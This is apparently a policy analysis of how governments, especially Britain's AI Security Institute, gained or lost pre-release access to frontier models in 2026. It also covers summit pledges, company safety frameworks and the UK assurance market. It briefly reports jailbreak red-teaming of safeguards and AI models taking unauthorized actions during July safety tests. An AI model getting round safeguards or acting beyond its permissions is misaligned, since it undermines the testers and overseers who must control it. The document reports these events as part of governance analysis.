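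The two sides disagree about whether the order was reasonable. Anthropic found that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, which they said had taken the best models away from defenders. But a senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and said its conduct had damaged trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The technical case for the order looks weak on Anthropic's evidence, so the officials' complaint about cooperation is a more believable reason for it than the vulnerability.

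The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26, it let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that on June 30, 18 days after the order, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company no longer needed a license to export either model. Fable 5 returned to users around the world on July 1.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. It had also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and substantial computing power for government research. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.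 If the old safeguards were already that strong, the promises may have done more than the new filter to end the dispute. Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. In a brief first round, it made progress toward a universal jailbreak but did not complete one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says no other tester had completed one either. Anthropic's account of the order attributes it to the Amazon report and does not mention AISI's result, so there is no good reason to think that the British finding prompted the order.

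Anthropic released Fable 5 after AISI had made progress toward a universal jailbreak, which would be more serious than the narrow technique in the Amazon report. The Amazon finding, however, reached officials who could order the model off the market, and they did so within days. AISI's result was incomplete, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits the argument that a finding has more effect when it reaches a government with legal authority over the developer.

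Britain received no exemption from the order, despite AISI's expertise and Britain's alliance with the United States. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that the model had been "switched off by a foreign government" while British researchers were studying it. In France, the presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau said that a country dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". The number of European customers made no visible difference to the outcome. Anthropic opposed the order but complied the same day.

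AISI's exclusion did not last. Less than four weeks after the government lifted the order, the institute was running Mythos 5 in the tests that went wrong in late July. Anthropic was still limiting the model mostly to American organizations at that time, so the US government or Anthropic must have been willing to treat AISI differently from most foreign users.

### American control over early releases

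The government also put pressure on OpenAI. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials wanted the company to release its next model to a small group of users first. OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" but that the company would cooperate. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order against Anthropic, so the government was not simply punishing Anthropic and warning OpenAI.

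*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An administration official disputed this, saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. Such pressure makes it difficult to tell whether a company made a decision freely or to avoid trouble with Washington, which makes the events of September harder to interpret.

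### One institute, two developers

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without letting AISI test it first, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 after AISI had tested it. The Financial Times first reported Anthropic's refusal the following week, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic, and cited the Astra test as proof that the institute remained in demand.

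This is the most useful comparison of the year because the same government sought access in both cases. AISI's staff and budget were the same, as were Britain's market and alliance, so none of these can explain why one company granted access and the other refused. The reason has to lie in the companies, the models, or how the US government dealt with each.

Differences between the models cannot fully explain the difference in access. GPT-6 Astra was about to go to the public, while Mythos 5.1 had weaker safeguards and was for vetted users only. Anthropic's announcement said Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to bring in other domestic and international partners. But Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though it was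 also restricted to selected American organizations.

AISI's July accident could have made Anthropic more cautious. Most of the unauthorized actions in those tests came from Mythos 5, and Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations while it improved containment and monitoring. It was still reviewing AISI's transcripts when it launched the new model. Anthropic would have had a reasonable case for waiting until AISI had repaired its test systems, but no official or company has given this as the reason. According to ITPro, Anthropic shared the model with similar American organizations. OpenAI's model also took unauthorized actions in the July tests, though much less often, but OpenAI still sent its next model to AISI.

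American pressure is the other obvious explanation. British officials blamed protectionism, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a fear in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future. In June, Anthropic had promised the US government a closer partnership, and it had more reason than OpenAI to avoid another quarrel. If it held the model back for that reason, Anthropic formally made the decision itself, but American power influenced it considerably.

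### The request to keep models from British testers

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models.

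Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interprets the request as covering these models.

A senior American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The second claim is hard to reconcile with events earlier in the year. Anthropic says that both the US government and AISI helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch, and does not say that either waited for the other. Later in June, OpenAI executives said that the voluntary process promised in Trump's June order did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release*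 (2026) reports that officials were still meeting technology leaders on August 4 to settle how a review would work. A formal policy could therefore have been only a few weeks old by late September.

The test of GPT-6 Astra fits the official's claim only if American testers finished before AISI began. They may have, because OpenAI had been working with the administration on its releases since the spring. If they did not, either the policy did not exist in early September or OpenAI did not follow it. The dates when each government received the model would settle this, but neither OpenAI nor the two governments have published them.

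The order of events is also uncertain for Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to restrict the model, and *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, also puts the restriction after the request. But Kommersant dates the White House's decision to late September, and Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI at the start of that month, so the decision cannot have caused that refusal. Officials may have spoken to Anthropic privately before they approached both companies, but this is a guess.

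### The October reversal

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that developers could again show AISI new models before release. According to Butcher's summary, this applied to Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. If the hold had also covered Google DeepMind, the US government had been able to keep a model built partly in London away from British government testers.

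Little is known about how Britain achieved this. The Telegraph credited private lobbying by Narayan, but the published accounts do not describe his arguments or what, if anything, Britain offered in return. He did not have to soften his public position. On October 12, the day after the report, he gave a speech in London promising legislation where necessary. Burnham had stayed out of the Nordic rules initiative in September, which may have pleased the White House, but no source connects that decision with AISI's access.

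The US government may also have had its own reasons to relent. It had asked that British testers wait until American ones had finished, so part of the restriction would have ended anyway once those reviews did. The administration was also becoming more willing to oversee AI in general. On October 9, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, treats the reversal as part of a softer attitude toward international safety work. Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters' questions when the story was published.

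At least one company acted on the reversal. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before its release. Lobbying probably helped bring about the reversal, and a close ally may find it easier than other countries to have such a request reconsidered. But the alliance had not prevented the request, and Britain regained access only because American officials agreed to restore it, and they could withdraw it again.

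### The cryptography briefing

In December, Britain learned of a dangerous AI finding through its intelligence ties. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced on December 5 that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both told the US government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret.

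The US government then briefed Britain. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use. The NCSC saw no immediate threat to the public. The Americans probably shared a good deal of technical detail, since the NCSC could hardly have confirmed the mathematics without it.

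This briefing counts as access because it gave Britain non-public information about what unreleased models had done. When AISI has a model, its staff choose the questions and may find something the developer missed, whereas in a briefing the US government decides what to pass on and when. To receive the briefing, Britain needed a trusted intelligence agency with good mathematicians, which it has had for far longer than a safety institute, and did not need the institute itself.

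Intelligence ties may matter more than testing access for learning about the most dangerous discoveries. A developer that finds a weakness in widely used encryption has strong reasons to tell its own government first and to keep the details from foreign testers. A country with good intelligence ties may then hear about it early, even if it has never tested a frontier model. But if the US government briefed France and Germany at the same time as Britain, the episode would be much weaker evidence of the value of Britain's particular alliance.

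### Five explanations compared

The table compares each episode with five reasons a government might gain or lose access. "No help" means the factor was present but did not protect access.

| Episode | Tester's skill | US jurisdiction | Alliance ties | Market size | Company choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI tests Mythos Preview in April, ENISA gets Mythos 5 by September | Good fit | May explain part of the later delay | Weak fit, since other allies lacked similar access | No help in April, perhaps some by September | Good fit |
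| June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No help | Strong fit | No help | No help | Poor fit, since Anthropic objected |
| AISI tests GPT-6 Astra but not Mythos 5.1 | Cannot explain the difference | Possible, if officials treated the companies differently | Cannot explain the difference | Cannot explain the difference | Good fit |
| September request and October reversal | No help at first, role in reversal unknown | Strong fit | No help at first, perhaps some in the reversal | No sign of a role | Poor fit |
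| December cryptography briefing | May have helped the NCSC judge the finding | Good fit | Strong fit | No sign of a role | Poor fit, beyond the decision to tell the US government first |

American jurisdiction explains more of these access decisions than any other factor. Whenever the US government clearly intervened, its decision determined access, regardless of the tester's skill, the alliance or the developer's preference. But jurisdiction mainly explains why access stopped. It does not explain why AISI, rather than a Canadian or German institute, was testing Mythos Preview in April, before the government had taken control of early releases.

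AISI's skill is a better explanation for its access. It had the staff and a record of useful findings, and developers kept returning to it when they were free to do so, even after its July accident. But Britain also had a close alliance with the United States, which makes the effects of skill and alliance hard to separate. A skilled institute in a country outside the alliance would help, but there was no such case in 2026. Canada and Australia provide a partial test because they have the alliance without a comparable institute, and by Narayan's account they did not have comparable access.

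The case that a large market helps a government get access to models rests on ENISA. The EU's market did not get it early access to Mythos, but may have helped it get access later. This is a harsh test of the theory, because Anthropic was not trying to sell Mythos to the European public. An ordinary commercial model would be a fairer test, now that the Commission can fine a company for refusing access. If a developer sold such a model in Europe, refused to let the Commission evaluate it and paid no penalty, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

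### Limits of the comparison

Five episodes are too few to rank five explanations with confidence, and they are not independent. They all took place within eight months under one American administration, and Anthropic was involved in every one. A dispute between that company and the White House could therefore be mistaken for a general rule about access. There is also no case of a Chinese developer granting or refusing early access to a closed model, so the importance of jurisdiction may be specific to the United States.

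The evidence is weaker than the number of news articles suggests. Accounts of the September request go back to Politico, which relied on a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An unnamed British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Accounts of the October reversal go back to the Telegraph. The evidence is stronger for the refusal of Mythos 5.1, though not for the reason behind it. AISI's Henry de Zoete acknowledged that the institute had not received the model.

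Unnamed officials also have their own interests. An American official benefits if a new restriction sounds like an old policy, and a British minister's allies benefit if the reversal sounds like his achievement. Reporters are more likely to notice when AISI loses access than when a smaller institute asks for a model and gets no reply, so refusals to Japan, Canada or South Korea could have been common in 2026 and gone unreported.

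The most important unknown is when American officials first asked Anthropic to keep models from AISI. If they first asked after September 1, Anthropic probably withheld Mythos 5.1 for its own reasons, which would be good evidence that access depends on company choice. If they asked in August, the refusal and the later request may have been parts of one American decision, but that would not explain why OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with AISI.

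## Summit pledges and the network of institutes

Since 2023, AI summits have led to a regular scientific survey, safety policies from a dozen companies and a network of testing institutes, but not to any rule that developers must obey. Governments publish the texts of summit pledges and the names of the signatories, so the pledges are easier to check than the private talks in which AISI gained and lost access to American models. Outsiders know about those talks mainly from unnamed officials.

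### Four summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak wanted the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 to unite rival governments around the dangers of advanced AI and to make Britain the place where they discussed those dangers. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 28 countries signed in total and that eight companies agreed to "deepen" access to their models before release.

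Governments also agreed to support a survey of the science of AI risk led by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, and his team has since published full editions. The companies' promise of access took longer to have an effect. A parliamentary committee was still worried about it six months later, but by the end of 2024 AISI had tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

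South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024 and wanted more specific promises from companies. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised that before the next summit, in Paris, each would publish a safety framework describing how it would handle severe risks from its models. The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* describes the participation of both American and Chinese companies as particularly significant. China's government attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

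France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest. About 60 countries and international bodies, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain, which had started the summit series 15 months earlier, said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. One lasting result was Current AI, a foundation that funds public-interest projects.

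India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, emphasized access to AI for developing countries. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. Companies promised to share anonymized data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. The United States probably endorsed the declaration more because it required little of governments than because US policy had changed.

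### The Paris Call and the next summit

President Macron sought firmer promises from a smaller group on November 9, 2026. About 50 people joined the talks by video. The talks produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in which governments, researchers and developers agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to warn one another about serious incidents. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to ensure they could shut down models under their control, even during training. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers.

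The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch government's later *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI without explanation.

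*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had signed in Seoul, so the Paris Call covers fewer of the largest developers than the Seoul pledge. Britain signed without the United States, though in September it had been reluctant to do the same with the Nordic initiative. Andy Burnham also used the talks to offer AISI's expertise, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026).

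The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak to be effective. It sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk. Companies will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer can sign without changing what it does.

The most useful promise is probably to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Depending on what the format included, outsiders might finally see when a tester reported a flaw and when the developer fixed it.

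The next summit will be a good time to check on that promise. It will be held in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from BAKOM, Switzerland's communications office. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* reports that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

### How many companies published a framework

The Seoul commitments are the easiest summit pledge to check because they had a deadline and required a public document. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added four companies to its list of signatories in February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

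| Date | Companies with a framework |
|---|---|
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 3: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| September 2024 | 4, with the addition of Magic, an American start-up |
| March 2025, a month after the deadline | 12, including a draft from xAI |
| Late 2025 | 12 |

The September count comes from *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Two months later, Adan, Guest and Araujo knew of only three (*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024), probably because Magic had not yet signed the commitments.

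*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories had not kept their promise to publish a frontier safety policy, including all three Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. METR's index of these policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, identifies the other five. Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing. IBM had summarized its existing practices without a plan for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

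The purpose of the pledge was for companies to describe what they would do about a severe risk from a frontier model, and the documents from IBM and Samsung don't do this. Counting them anyway would raise compliance from 60% to 70%.

### How good the frameworks were

A company can meet a deadline with a very weak document, so Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the contents of all 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The researchers, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria for how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks and governs its own decisions. They gave a score and their reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, with supporting quotes from the framework.

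Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score any company earned on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting practices their competitors already use.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a score of 18% does not mean that companies kept 18% of their promises. A company may be more or less careful in practice than on paper. The researchers adapted their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their safety practices. They acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgment.

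Signatories to the Seoul pledge promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In the assessment, every company scored under 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, so a company that promises to stop at "severe" risk can decide what the word means after it has already spent heavily on the model.

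It is also often unclear who would make that decision. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a senior executive in charge of risk. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Several measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let the whole industry lower its standards.

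### Whether the pledge caused the frameworks

At most eight of the 12 companies with frameworks wrote their first one because of the Seoul summit pledge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, and Magic published one before it signed.

The timing suggests that the pledge affected some of them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published in early February 2025, as the deadline arrived. They would probably not have published so close together if they had been responding only to general pressure from customers and staff. The count then stayed at 12 for the rest of the year, which also suggests that the deadline mattered.

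However, companies are more likely to sign promises they already intend to keep. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found this pattern in an earlier set of American pledges. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 generally scored higher than those that signed later, although both groups had more than 15 months to comply before the scoring. The study attributes the difference to the pledges being a better fit with the first group's existing business practices. The Seoul companies could have self-selected in the same way.

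New laws make later evidence even harder to interpret. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must supply a framework to the EU AI Office, and California requires large frontier developers to publish one. A company that published or updated a framework in 2026 may have been complying with California law rather than keeping its Seoul pledge. The EU does not require publication, so a company missing from METR's list may still have written a framework that only officials can read.

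The pledge may have contributed to these laws. Legislators can more easily require a document that a dozen companies have already produced, because the companies cannot claim that producing it is impossible. If the pledge did contribute, the summit's largest effect was to prepare a voluntary practice for legislation. But METR and Anthropic had promoted the idea before Seoul, and lawmakers could have taken it directly from them. Drafting records from Brussels and Sacramento would be the best way to settle this.

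The idea also spread in China, although the Chinese signatories published nothing. A Carnegie Endowment article listed by METR describes how Chinese companies' own AI Safety Commitments mirror the Seoul ones. The companies may have preferred a Chinese pledge to one organized by Britain and South Korea.

### Who founded the Network and who runs it

The Network also began in Seoul, where Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched it, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) from the Washington think tank CSIS. Germany and Italy signed the founding statement but take part only through the EU, and Kenya joined instead. The ten members, unchanged since then, are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

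CSIS argued that the US government could gain from the Network because safety practices agreed there would mainly affect American companies. It added that the Network would put American officials in the same forum as the EU AI Office, which was then preparing rules for developers that were almost all American. A country with a large AI industry can therefore have a commercial reason to lead on safety standards.

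The Trump administration kept the Network but changed its purpose. In December 2025, CAISI hosted a meeting in San Diego where members dropped "safety" from the Network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain had become Network Coordinator. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

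Britain coordinates the work but does not necessarily decide its content. NIST says the consensus reached in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guidance on automated tests. NIST has an interest in saying so, but AISI also acknowledges the American guidance as a source.

### Joint tests

Network members have run several tests together, mainly to find out whether institutes in different countries get the same results. In November 2024, teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, several languages and whether it invented facts when answering from a given text. They found that seemingly small differences in method could change the scores.

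In 2025, Singapore's institute led a test of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. Testers tried to get the models to help with crimes, reveal private information or ignore their safeguards. The safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Testers also found that people needed to check the work of the AI models used to grade the responses. The exercise on AI agents described earlier came next.

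Because the exercises tested models with downloadable weights, every member could take part without a developer's permission. The members with the least access could also contribute something the others lacked. Kenyan testers, for example, are better placed than Californian engineers to tell whether a model's refusal in Kiswahili makes sense. A country without frontier developers can improve testing in this way, but developers have not publicly said that they changed a model because of these exercises.

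### From broad principles to written guidance

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of consensus that the Network published in February 2026. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they begin, explain their methods, check the quality of their results and consider different languages and cultures. Few competent testers would disagree with these points. The members could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be. The signatories of the Paris Call will have to settle this, among other things, to publish results in a common format.

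AISI promised more detailed guidance later in the year, and the Network completed it in time for a July meeting in Seoul. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says it builds on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's guidance on automated tests, and adds advice for independent testers. It covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep records that reveal errors.

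Comparability matters because two institutes can test the same model without making a mistake and still report different results. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a hacking task on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will usually report a failure, while one that allows ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Their governments could then draw opposite conclusions about the model.

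Individual members also wrote about questions that the Network had left open. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a complete AI product instead of only the model inside it. Canada's institute argued for openness about methods, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or prepare a model for the test. The French institute advised testers who are short of time to start by working out which results would change somebody's decision. If institutes did this and then recorded the decision, their influence would be much easier to assess.

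### What the Network cannot do

The Network cannot compel developers to provide models or members to follow its guidance. In 2024, Adan and colleagues described it as a gathering of separate bodies rather than an organization in its own right, with no formal procedure for making decisions or admitting members. They proposed a secretariat, voting members and permanent working groups. The coordinator's role is a modest step toward that structure.

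In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to keep new models from Britain's AISI, which coordinates the Network the United States had founded. Britain's membership in the Network did not protect it, and nothing in the Network's published work gave it a way to challenge the request.

A network without powers can still share what its members learn, so a member without access to a new model could benefit from another's results. But Adan and colleagues point out that developers may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know it will pass on the findings. AISI would therefore risk losing some of its access if it shared everything with the other members. Governments also keep some results secret for security reasons.

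China's absence is a larger gap. The Network includes the United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not China, home of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Members can test downloadable Chinese models, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3, but they have no regular way to hear about a model before its release or to ask Chinese testers to check the results. Chinese officials also have little reason to trust guidance from a group in which one member's stated aim is to counter authoritarian influence.

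Adan and colleagues suggested admitting Chinese researchers or university centers as observers or associate members, which would keep some technical contact without sharing sensitive information with the Chinese government. Their admission looks less likely now than in 2024. China has proposed its own world AI organization in Shanghai, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the trend. A Network without China can still make tests more reliable among allies, but it cannot broker between the United States and China.

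### How much other countries copied Britain

Nine other governments belong to the Network, but not all of them copied AISI. The United States announced its institute in the same month as Britain. The EU AI Office came out of the AI Act, Singapore gave the task to a center that had existed since 2022, and France brought together existing laboratories. Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia are stronger cases, because each created a new institute after Bletchley. India did too, outside the Network. That makes about five plausible imitators, and some may have copied the American institute as much as the British one.

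The newer institutes copied AISI's name and general idea more than its scale or its access to models. None is known to test unreleased American models as regularly as AISI does.

Inspect, AISI's testing software, is better evidence of influence. AISI released it in May 2024, and METR later began moving its work there from its own testing system, Vivaria, presumably because Inspect was better or easier to maintain. Anyone can download Inspect without registering, so its users are hard to count. Tests built with the same software are easier to repeat and compare, so Britain may influence how others test models even when it has no access to those models.

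British influence on the EU's Code of Practice is plausible but harder to demonstrate. The code asks developers to draw out a model's full abilities during testing and usually to bring in independent evaluators. Both practices are central to AISI's work. Two of the experts who led the drafting, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl, had worked on or for the British institute. But METR and several developers used similar methods, so the code might have contained the same requirements without British influence.

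The clearest documented influence is from American guidance to the Network, since the Network's July document builds on NIST's. CAISI's staff may have learned some of their methods from joint tests with AISI in 2024, but the fact that both institutes use a method does not show which used it first.

### What hosting gained each country

The table compares the four hosts using Stanford HAI's investment figures for 2025.

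| Host | Private AI investment ($ billion) | Main lasting result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | 5.9 | The scientific survey and companies' promise of access |
| South Korea, with Britain, 2024 | 1.8 | Company safety frameworks and the Network |
| France, 2025 | 4.4 | A public-interest foundation |
| India, 2026 | 4.1 | A declaration that both superpowers endorsed |

Britain gained the most for its own institute, AISI, because the promises made at Bletchley gave it a reason to ask for unreleased models. South Korea put Seoul's name on the best-known company commitments and announced its own institute at the summit. France attracted investment pledges and became a natural host for the Paris Call. India got the United States and China to join the same declaration, although the text was weak.

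The size of the host's AI industry does not predict these results. South Korea had the smallest private AI investment of the four hosts, but its summit produced the most concrete commitments. Four summits are too few for a firm conclusion, and Britain's role in the Seoul summit makes it hard to separate the two countries' influence. Political timing seems to matter more than industry size. The British and American governments both wanted safety commitments in 2023 and 2024, but by February 2025 neither would sign the French statement.

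Hosting a summit also gave countries little control over their own companies. In South Korea, Naver published a safety framework, but Samsung's framework did not cover frontier risks. Mistral, which is based in Paris, had still not published one in late 2025, although the deadline was the Paris summit.

Switzerland, which will host the 2027 AI summit in Geneva, has a much smaller AI industry than the United States or China. It wants to present itself as a "dynamic research and innovation hub", according to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025). President Guy Parmelin has urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers do not control AI governance, BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports. A country evidently does not need a frontier developer to host such a summit, but any binding commitments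 will need the agreement of the governments of the countries where those developers are based.

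## Whether safety leadership builds a domestic industry

The Swiss government hopes its 2027 summit will advertise Switzerland as a research hub, much as Rishi Sunak hoped in 2023 that a safety institute would bring AI companies to Britain. American developers have since expanded quickly in London, but they mostly cite talent and customers as their reasons. Britain's safety work more plausibly supports AI assurance, the business of testing and certifying AI systems, though that business was already substantial when the institute opened.

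### Who counts as an assurance firm

A bank might pay an assurance firm to check whether its lending software treats applicants fairly, or buy a tool that runs the checks. According to DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), 524 firms sell such products and services in Britain. They employ about 12,500 people and add £1.01 billion a year to the economy (the value of what they produce minus what they buy from other businesses).

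Only 84 of these firms specialize in assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion of the total. The others are 225 AI developers, 182 companies with broader businesses and 33 that use AI and do assurance work in-house. Specialists and AI developers together employ 96% of the 12,500 workers, which means many of them probably work for companies that build AI. The count leaves out universities and non-profits because they don't sell commercial services.

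This definition of assurance seems broad. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) estimates that the whole British AI sector had 64,539 jobs in 2023. If this figure and the assurance jobs figure were both right and comparable, nearly one in five people in British AI would have worked in assurance. The two studies define their firms differently, but that share is hard to believe unless assurance includes a lot of general consulting and compliance work.

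Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the 12,500 jobs to a cluster of organizations that grew up around AISI and the Bletchley summit, but this can't be right. The consultancy Frontier Economics made the estimates, and Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement site, lists what appears to be its contract for the work, which ran from late November 2023 to late March 2024. AISI was less than five months old when the contract ended. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's examples of the cluster are the think tank GovAI, Apollo Research and the AI company Faculty, and all three are older than the institute. AISI may well have helped them grow, but nobody has published a count of assurance jobs before and after it opened.

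### Forecasts for 2035

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says the sector could be worth more than £18.8 billion a year by 2035 if Britain removes barriers to the wider use of AI. Frontier Economics' earlier *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* projects a much lower figure by extending the growth of the previous five years. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the roadmap for a figure of nearly £20 billion, but give the date as 2030.

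| Projection | Value | Yearly growth needed from £1.01 billion in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent growth continues | £6.53 billion by 2035 | About 18% |
| Britain removes barriers to AI adoption | £18.8 billion by 2035 | About 30% |
| Cavanaugh and Camilleri's version | Nearly £20 billion by 2030 | More than 60% |

At a steady 30% a year, the sector would reach only about £5 billion in 2030. Even the lowest projection assumes that a very young market can keep up its early pace for more than a decade, but small markets often grow fast because they start from almost nothing. Estimates of demand are also vague. DSIT puts the gap between what customers spend and what they might spend at £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion.

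Most of this growth would have little to do with frontier models. The specialists' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, and many buy assurance to protect their reputations. In DSIT's survey of business leaders, 98% knew of risk assessments but only 35% knew of red-teaming, which is central to AISI's work.

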